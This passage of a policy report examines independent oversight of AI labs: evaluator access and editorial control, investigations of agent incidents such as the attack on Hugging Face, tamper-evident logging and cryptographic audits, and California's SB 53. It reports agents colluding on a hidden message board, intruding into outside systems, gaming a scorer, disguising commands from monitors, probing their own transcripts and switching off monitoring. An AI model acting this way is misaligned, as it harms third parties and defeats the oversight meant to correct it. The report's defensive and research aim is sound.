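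Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, though these evaluators would still need Anthropic's permission to come back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies can use their control over access as leverage over what evaluators report.

According to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. One could read the refusal as a sign of independence, or worry that Goodfire might not impartially assess a company that could still buy it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the conflict matters less than it would if the public relied on Goodfire for assurance.

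### Who decides what evaluators publish

Despite the earlier promises of editorial independence, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Both companies partly disputed this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. For new firms, Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides build a working relationship. If Anthropic counts Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, Faculty will need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full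 text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

When METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the post. A security engineer could have checked the post for secrets. Because communications staff are also responsible for the company's public image, readers may suspect that they checked for more than secrets, although METR did not report that they changed its findings. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR instead wrote private reports for the participating companies, which approved what non-public information it could disclose. Companies have less influence over a report if they can approve particular facts but not the whole text.

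Evaluators may also soften a report even without a company veto. METR and Redwood acknowledged that, after feedback from OpenAI, they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face incident. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they also said that their drafting was influenced by a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. The worry was reasonable, because a harsher report might have led the next company to let nobody in. Evaluators would have less reason to worry if companies could not turn them away.

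Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. It also objects that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Different terms are defensible if they reflect the different questions assessors are studying, since someone who examines alignment tests needs different records from someone who examines a training run. It is harder to see why an assessor's question should determine whether it can publish results about internal models, which Transluce cannot do.

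### Trade secrets, security and missing standards

The companies defend these restrictions mainly by arguing that evaluators could carry valuable information to a competitor. An outsider who reads training code may learn techniques that were expensive to develop, and will still know them after the assessment ends. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar measures, including vetting evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off site, and requiring a waiting period before they join a rival.

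Some of these measures would make evaluations worse. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, but one of its arguments for outside evaluators is that they can develop specialist knowledge of deceptive AI and use it at several developers. An evaluator who could work at only one company at a time would build that experience more slowly. Few people probably have the right skills, so companies might also have to wait for one another's evaluators. Separate teams within the same organisation would be a compromise, as long as they could share their methods without sharing either company's secrets.

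The information an evaluator needs can also be a trade secret. For example, how a company rewards a model in training is commercially valuable, but it is also evidence about whether the model has learned to hide its reasoning. Someone with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. When the two sides disagree, the company usually gets its way because it controls the information. The evaluator and the company could appoint a third person, with access to the full report and no stake in the result, to decide whether a passage needs to stay secret.

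OpenAI says that it developed its procedures with the assessors to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that norms for embedded assessments "have yet to be standardized". It published its terms partly to advance discussion of those norms. The lack of standards reasonably explains some of the differences between the agreements, but it also leaves the companies free to decide what counts as adequate access. The signatories of the White House accord did not specify how the independent reviews they promised should work.

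Evaluators and companies already agree on some possible standards. OpenAI has said that the two sides should settle scope and access before testing begins and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that assessors should control their findings while companies protect sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues would also make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the evaluators' reports, and would send serious unresolved problems to the board or another oversight body. The company would publish which recommendations it accepted and report its progress, so that outsiders could see whether it had fixed what the evaluators found.

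## What incident investigations reveal about monitoring

An incident tests a company's safeguards at a time nobody chose, whereas an evaluator working inside the company sees them only on the days she looks. Staff can't prepare for an incident, and it involves real misbehavior rather than a test case that might be unrealistic. Afterwards, investigators can ask whether logs existed, who noticed the problem first, how long that took, whether anyone could stop the agent, and when the company told the people affected. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often the safeguards catch misbehavior, but it may expose a broken step in a procedure that looked sound on paper.

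A single figure for the delay in warning a victim combines the time a company took to discover the incident with the time it then took to disclose it. One company might take three months to discover an incident and then warn the victim within days, while another discovers it at once but waits weeks to tell the victim. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to discovery.

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

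In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show what the models could do, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from one another. METR and Redwood investigated the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on the same day in August as METR's, gives dates for what OpenAI's staff noticed and did.

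Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's account mentions no escalation at that point.

On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal service as an improvised message board. The staff on call understood roughly what was happening but wrongly advised that there was no need to stop the run. On GovAI's measures, the case would have counted as a success for reaching human review and as a failure only at the escalation stage.

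Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked out the internal service, and an alert followed the next day. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, rebuilt it and revoked the agents' credentials, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know at the time about the message board or why it mattered, although responders had seen it eight days earlier. The company seems to have repaired the faulty software without asking why its agents kept attacking it.

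The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and lost access on 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous AI system had attacked the company, that Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible, and that it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

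At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

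OpenAI's monitoring never directly detected the attack on Hugging Face. The 19 July alert concerned activity that, by OpenAI's account, played no part in the attack. Without that alert, OpenAI might have learned of its own role in the attack only when Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

Shutting down the model also took several attempts. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using that family of research models was off. They then found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. A company that can't quickly list where a model is running will have the same trouble calculating its monitoring coverage.

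Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on the earlier alerts. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In late July, before these dates were public, outsiders knew only that at least a week had passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery of its role. Counting from 26 May, the delay was eight weeks. Early estimates of a delay are best treated as minimums.

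### What outsiders could establish in six days

METR and Redwood sent three researchers to OpenAI for six days, rather than the planned two, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had the contents of the main message board and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

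The team tested whether these records were complete, much as an auditor would. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent session that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts contained a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, often because its software environment had reset.

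Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), far more than three people could read in six days. So the researchers gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credit that OpenAI provided free. The agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also hard to check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable.

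GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The count of agents on the message board is fairly reliable because it comes largely from a simple text search. Conclusions about why the agents acted as they did deserve more caution.

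For anyone auditing a control protocol, the investigation's limited scope was a bigger problem than its limited time. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about the models' behaviour, and excluded how well the safeguards worked and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI also chose the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. That period includes the alert of 27 June, but the team saw only one transcript from before 6 July and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. The team did not see OpenAI's report before it was published or check its claims. Advisers including the security company CrowdStrike validated OpenAI's key findings, but OpenAI had hired them. The public account of who ignored which alert therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

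Even so, the outside investigation found things missing from OpenAI's report. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had disguised some of their commands, apparently as small experiments. The two statements may refer to different runs, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would have had no reason to question its claim about the logs.

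### Slower discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April and the start of Anthropic's review to 23 July. Anthropic suspended its hacking tests that same day, had identified all three incidents by 24 July, and told the organisations on 27 July.

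Anthropic took about a day to find evidence of the intrusions that had been in its files for around three months. Logging had therefore worked, but either no monitor was checking these transcripts for this behaviour, or one flagged it and nobody followed up. Victims could not be relied on to detect the intrusions either. The news site The State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed.

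Random sampling would probably have missed these incidents too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six of them, according to its disclosure, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). An auditor would have had to sample about 55,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. A targeted search was much more practical, but it required knowing what to search for.

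The other case also involves OpenAI. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents reached non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out and between 10 and 40 more to tell the government, depending on when in August it learned.

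These dates don't explain why detection was so slow. OpenAI's monitoring might not have covered the agent, might have missed what it did, or might have raised a flag that nobody read. The source of the later delay is clearer, because OpenAI knew about the incident before the government did. OpenAI may have spent some of that time confirming what the agent had seen, but even an incomplete warning would have let the government start checking its records.

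| Incident | Event | Company found out | Victim told | Total delay | Where the procedure failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July, after finding the intrusion itself | 9 days | Coverage, review and escalation |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days | Notification; an earlier failure in coverage, flagging or review |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | April (earliest) | 23–24 July | 27 July | At least 88 days for the earliest | Flagging or review |

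Anthropic's total delay was about as long as OpenAI's in the Medicare case, but only three days of it came after Anthropic had identified the incidents. A law requiring companies to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovery would have shortened the Medicare delay but barely shortened Anthropic's. It would also give companies a reason not to look hard for incidents, unless the law separately required them to monitor.

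### METR's proposal for outside investigations

On 28 July, the day before its researchers arrived at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it thoroughly.

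METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active. Investigators should follow how the agents' reasoning changed and find out whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants to know whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with its cause.

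METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. The OpenAI investigation was of this narrower kind:

| Access that METR proposes | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
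| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of training data for similar behaviour | None; the causes in training were out of scope |

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data and retraining to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would be expensive, but unlike reading transcripts, it could support a claim about what caused the behaviour.

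Most of these questions are about the model, and only the one about active safeguards deals directly with the control protocol. To find out why nobody stopped the run on 27 June, an investigator would need the alert, the notes and messages of the staff on call, the instructions they were following, and a list of who had the authority to halt a test. The staff may have lacked that authority, or had it and considered the activity normal for a hacking test, and each case would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. An evaluator who already had continuing access could collect this evidence while the staff still remembered their reasoning.

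### What the companies changed

Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding rather than on research runs such as ExploitGym. Its 99.9 per cent figure for coding traffic therefore did not cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI now aims to monitor the chain of thought in every workload that connects a model to tools, but an outsider can't assume that it has reached this goal.

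The gap extended to training. When OpenAI reviewed records from one of the research model's training runs after the incident, it found that agents had probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on. The records existed before the July tests began, but OpenAI hadn't found the pattern until this review. Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents, which implies that much of that use had previously lacked it.

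OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but engineers have since studied this attack closely. A page also might not have been enough, given how staff handled the alert of 27 June.

The new rules for responding may therefore matter more than the extra coverage. OpenAI has a 30-minute target for notifying staff, and it now expects the teams it pages to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the run continued by default. If the same limits had applied on 19 July, the runs would have paused by about 13:03, an hour and forty minutes before the agents began reading the secrets.

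OpenAI is also building tools to halt whole classes of tests at once, and to stop a test automatically if nobody answers a page. It plans to specify who decides on a pause and which teams must take part, which suggests this was unclear in July. An evaluator could check the pause rule by taking the serious pages that staff couldn't dismiss in time and counting how many led to a pause.

After the intruders moved through its systems over a weekend, Hugging Face also changed its procedures so that serious alerts page a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

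### Incidents that nobody notices

Investigators can study only the incidents that somebody notices, and these are unlikely to be typical. OpenAI's agents caused an outage and attacked a company that was watching for intruders. Anthropic found its cases because a competitor had announced one. An agent that breaks nothing at a company that isn't watching for intruders may never appear in any record. METR's Frontier Risk Report documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and that number must be a minimum.

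Ranking companies by how many incidents they report would also be a mistake. Suppose two companies each have five serious incidents a year. One detects 80 per cent of them and reports four on average. The other detects 10 per cent, so it has a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) of detecting none, and will probably look safer. If the second company then improves its monitoring, its reported incidents will rise even if its agents behave no worse.

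A record with few reported incidents is more convincing when the company explains how it searched for them. Readers learn much more from Anthropic's figure of 141,006 runs than from a statement that it knew of no other incidents. But the search covered only hacking tests, so it could not have found an agent sabotaging code in everyday work, and it missed the set of transcripts that later turned out to contain the January incident.

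A company that reports no incidents could publish the number of sessions it searched, what it searched for, and how many planted cases the same search found. If the search found 18 of 20 planted break-ins and no real ones, outsiders would have some reason to think there were few real ones. If it found only three of the 20, finding no real ones would be very weak evidence of that.

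## Logs that cannot be quietly altered

Investigators and auditors mostly work from logs that the company keeps, so they have to trust that nobody has changed them. The company could change them, and so could an AI agent with access to the logging system. In October 2026, METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that companies should treat observability tools (software that records what a system does) as security-critical infrastructure. This would mean guarding logs against the company's own AI agents as well as intruders.

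According to The Decoder, the 44 incidents in METR's Frontier Risk Report included attempts by agents to cover their tracks, and METR (2026) found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had looked into tampering with their own transcripts. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three common command-line coding agents and found that two could rewrite their own transcripts when running without permission checks. The software later reloaded a transcript without checking whether it had changed. Tampering with the local transcript matters less if the company immediately copies each entry to a system the agent can't reach, but the company's own staff could still alter the copy.

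### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With modern hash functions, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so a hash works as a fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each log entry carries a fingerprint that depends on everything before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks and records agents' permissions, builds one as follows:

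1. The software numbers the new entry.
2. It hashes the entry's contents together with its number and the previous entry's hash.
3. It stores the result with the entry and uses it when hashing the next one.

If somebody changes entry 500, its contents no longer match its hash. If they recompute that hash, entry 501 no longer matches, because its hash depends on the old hash of entry 500. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering 100 times each, including deleting and reordering entries, and the check caught all 500 attempts. But the simulated attacker lacked the secret key used to compute the hashes. A company tampering with its own log would have that key.

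Such a company could alter entry 500, recompute every later hash, and produce a new chain that passes the check. To expose this, an outsider needs a copy of the latest hash from before the change. Suppose the company sends its latest hash to an auditor every midnight. She can learn practically nothing about the log's contents from the hash. In September, she recomputes the chain up to the end of 4 April and compares the result with the hash she received that night. If anyone has since altered an earlier entry, the two will differ. The company can still alter entries before it sends the next hash, so it should send hashes often, perhaps every minute.

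To check one entry against the latest hash of a long chain, an auditor must work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. To show that entry 3 belongs to a log of eight entries, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines it with the other three in order, and checks that the result matches the root she already holds. For ten million entries, she would need only 24 hashes, less than a kilobyte. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end.

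An auditor can therefore check sampled records without receiving the rest of the log. If she picks the entry numbers at random after the company deposits the root, the company can't replace unfavorable records with better ones.

Tamper-evident logs can also remain verifiable after routine deletion. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes and a record of each decision, so the chain still passes its check. An auditor who arrived in September could still count the decisions made since March, though she couldn't read the deleted material.

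### Certificate Transparency

These methods are well established. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording agent sessions, traces them from early work on timestamping documents to Certificate Transparency, which uses Merkle trees to protect web browsing. A bank's website shows visitors a certificate from an organisation that vouches for its identity. If that organisation makes a mistake or is hacked, an impostor might get a certificate in the bank's name. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where the bank can look for any it didn't request. According to *Right to History* (2026), it now protects billions of certificates. The same paper cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof, so the size of an AI company's log should not be an obstacle.

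Certificate Transparency works partly because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack signed evidence of acceptance by a log, so an impostor gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs. An AI company could similarly have its code repository reject agents' changes that lack a receipt from the log. A logging failure would then stop the agent's work, so someone would soon report the problem. However, the rule would cover only systems that check for receipts, and the company might be reluctant to halt its agents whenever logging failed.

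Agent logs contain trade secrets and personal data, so a company can't publish them as Certificate Transparency publishes certificates. It could publish the logs' Merkle roots, but readers would still depend on an auditor with access to the entries.

### What a chip can vouch for

An unaltered log doesn't show that the software the company described wrote it. Hardware attestation can help show this. Some processors can run software in an enclave, a protected part of the machine designed to prevent even the machine's operator from seeing or changing what happens inside. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software loaded into it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider checks the signature with the chip maker's public key, then compares the hash with the hash of software she has inspected.

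Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this to safety tests where the auditor wants to keep the questions secret and the developer the model. Both send their material encrypted to an enclave, which runs the test and publishes a signed result tied to hashes of the model and the test. A user can later check that the model answering her is the one that was tested.

Schnabl and colleagues ran their prototype on Amazon's enclaves, using Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that they compressed to fit in memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual chip for running AI models. The enclave handled under two tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics processor. They expect that graphics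 processors with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. Very large models remain difficult because, in 2025, the protection did not extend across several graphics processors.

A company could run its control protocol's monitor in an enclave and attach a signed report to each rating. An auditor repeating an earlier rating would then know which version of the monitor had produced the original. But the report covers only what the chip has hashed. A setting caused Anthropic's filters to stop blocking contractors' conversations, and an attestation that covered the program but not its settings could have looked normal.

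Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, and researchers have found attacks on several kinds of enclave. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running a test on hardware from different makers so that readers can choose which report to believe. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model or the test questions.

### Proofs about a computation

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement to another without revealing anything else (*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, 2026), and it doesn't require trust in a chip maker. For example, a company could publish a hash of its monitor's weights (the numbers the model learned in training). It could then prove that this monitor rated a particular transcript as low-risk without disclosing the weights. The proof would not show that the rating was right or that the transcript was complete.

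An early application to AI audits was *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). In its scheme, called ZkAudit, a developer publishes hashes of its training data and model weights, then proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request a calculation on the hidden data or model and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct. The scheme reveals the model's architecture, and it can't detect harmful examples planted in the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is also much harder than proving a single answer, because training runs for a long time and often involves randomness.

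The main obstacle has been the amount of computation required. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proof times of 104 to 526 seconds for versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, with only 16 tokens of text. An older system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds for Llama-2-7B in a test reported by *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). As recently as April 2026, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

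That judgement already looks dated. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proofs for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B that work out at roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, partly because of a better graphics processor. *Sable*'s proofs are not yet zero-knowledge, so they don't guarantee that the weights stay secret. According to the same paper, another system, FlashProve, produces zero-knowledge proofs at a similar speed per active parameter.

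Even at *Sable*'s speed, proving a 32-billion-parameter monitor's rating of a million-token transcript would take four to seven hours, and probably longer because some of the work grows faster than the transcript's length. Some transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation were longer than a million tokens. A company could do this for a sample of 59 transcripts, but could hardly do it for all 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag each week. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for audits on demand, sampled proofs for high-volume activity, and enclaves where people trust the hardware.

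*Towards Verifiable AI* proposes a protocol that needs less computation. The company commits to a Merkle tree of the model's intermediate calculations and reveals only those along one path through the network. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. However, the proof is about 3.4 megabytes, compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it discloses some of the weights.

### Events that never reached the log

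All these methods can prove that a record is unchanged, or that a computation was correct, even when an event is missing from the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal because it can protect only the events that reach it. Auditors therefore need a separate test of population completeness, meaning whether the record includes every event.

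*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log alone cannot show whether a person approved every email an agent sent. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and the log records both. If the agent also sends a third, unapproved email and the log omits it, the log is identical to the one in the first case. Signing the log or depositing its hash with an outsider does not change this.

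In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hash chain catches false records written by a harness, the software that runs an agent and records what it does. They made the harness leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. All 28 false records passed the hash chain check. OpenAI has met the same problem in practice. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports several cases in which an agent launched a new deployment with monitoring off, so the monitor covered the agent but not the new deployment. OpenAI now plans to automatically shut down any category of workload that lacks an adequate case for its monitoring.

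An auditor can look for such gaps through reconciliation, the accountants' term for comparing the log with a separately kept record. Suppose a company's computing records show 10 million agent calls in a month, and its monitor's log holds 9.4 million. The 600,000 missing calls, 6 per cent of the total, need an explanation. The auditor breaks them down by platform and day and finds that:

- 350,000 were failed calls that produced no output, so there was nothing to monitor;
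- 200,000 came from model tests that the company had chosen not to monitor, which its published coverage figure should mention;
- 50,000 came from one coding platform over two days in May, when its connection to the monitor was down.

If she had compared only the totals, she might have missed other errors. For example, if the log had recorded 300,000 calls twice, it would cover only 9.1 million different calls, and the real gap would be 9 per cent. It is safer to give every call an identifier and match the records one by one in both directions. A call missing from the log may not have been monitored, and a log entry with no matching call may be a duplicate or fabricated.

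Dai and colleagues tested this by keeping a second log, outside the harness's control, of the messages between harness and model and of the programs the agent ran. Comparing the two logs exposed all 28 false records. In a later test, with the rules fixed beforehand, the comparison caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. AI models reading the altered records without the second log did much worse. The most reliable detected about half of the alterations, and one that detected more also wrongly flagged two in five clean records. The comparison also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used harness, had dropped some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 ordinary runs, though nobody intended to deceive. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to agents that run for days.

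A mismatch doesn't always show who was at fault. In one of Zhao's invented cases, an agent's signed log shows three emails and the company's mail gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. To find out, the auditor needs another record, such as a log of which program connected to the gateway.

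Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model supplier's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched their own log exactly. A frontier developer running its own models has no outside supplier, but a separate team could keep the computing records. A cloud provider's bills could also give a rough check, though a bill for machine hours wouldn't show how many calls the agents made. Network records may help too. When an agent went beyond the scope of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, general monitoring detected unusual traffic, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

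### What companies use now

Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept logs designed to be append-only, one with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote them. The other thirteen kept no such log. A developer may have built better records around its internal agents, but no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it deposits hashes of its agent logs with an outsider or reconciles those logs with computing records while an auditor observes.

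Apple already uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some of its AI requests, so that a user's device can check a server's software before sending it anything. This is meant to protect users' privacy, not to supervise agents. Attested safety tests and zero-knowledge audits of large models are still research prototypes.

Standards may push companies towards tamper-evident logs. A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, would require agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. As Zhao points out, the draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty. Its list of minimum fields also omits details such as an email's recipient, so a log could include every required field without showing where an agent had sent a file.

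## Evidence that the law can compel

Companies provide nearly all the evidence described so far voluntarily. An AI developer can turn an evaluator away, and it doesn't have to deposit hashes of its logs with anyone unless a law or contract requires it. Some laws require companies to publish or report information regularly. Others let a regulator demand particular records, and a court can order disclosure in a lawsuit. How much an outsider learns about a control protocol depends on which companies and activities the law covers, and on whether anyone checks what the company submits.

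| Law or agreement | Whom it binds | Does it reach internal use? | Evidence it produces | Who checks | Cost of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Published framework, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | Attorney General, without routine audits | Up to $1 million per violation |
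| California's Unfair Competition Law | Businesses generally | Yes, if the company misdescribes it or breaks another law | Answers to subpoenas, then documents and testimony in a lawsuit | Attorney General and the court | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers that put models on the EU market | Disputed | Documents, answers and access to models, on demand | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
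| EU rules on high-risk systems | Suppliers and deployers | Yes, for listed uses such as recruitment | Logs and records of human oversight | National authorities | Fines for misleading the authorities |
| White House accord | Six companies | Not specified | Whatever the signatories and their auditors release | Outside auditors | None under the accord |

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Nolan (2026) summarises its main duties in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and make no misleading statements about whether they follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models,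 including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The Act exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't read them, and the office sees only the company's own account. A summary might describe offline monitoring of internal agents without mentioning that one platform had been disconnected since May, and nothing in the Act would lead an inspector to the missing records. If the omission came to light, the state could seek a penalty, but the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that didn't know about the gap might escape a penalty.

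SB 53's rules on incidents are also narrow. A developer could lose control of its agents many times without having to report it under this law. As enacted in 2025, the Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that counts only when it happens outside a test designed to provoke the deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported that the Hugging Face attack injured anyone. METR found that some of the agents had disguised their commands, which might count as deception, but OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk was great enough.

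OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 the company called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert suggested that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but it is a reason to look at who would bear the cost.

### Which employees the law protects

Employees may know that a company isn't running the safeguards its framework describes. SB 53 forbids a developer from retaliating against employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the Act or a serious danger from catastrophic risk. This might not protect an engineer who maintains the logging service. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

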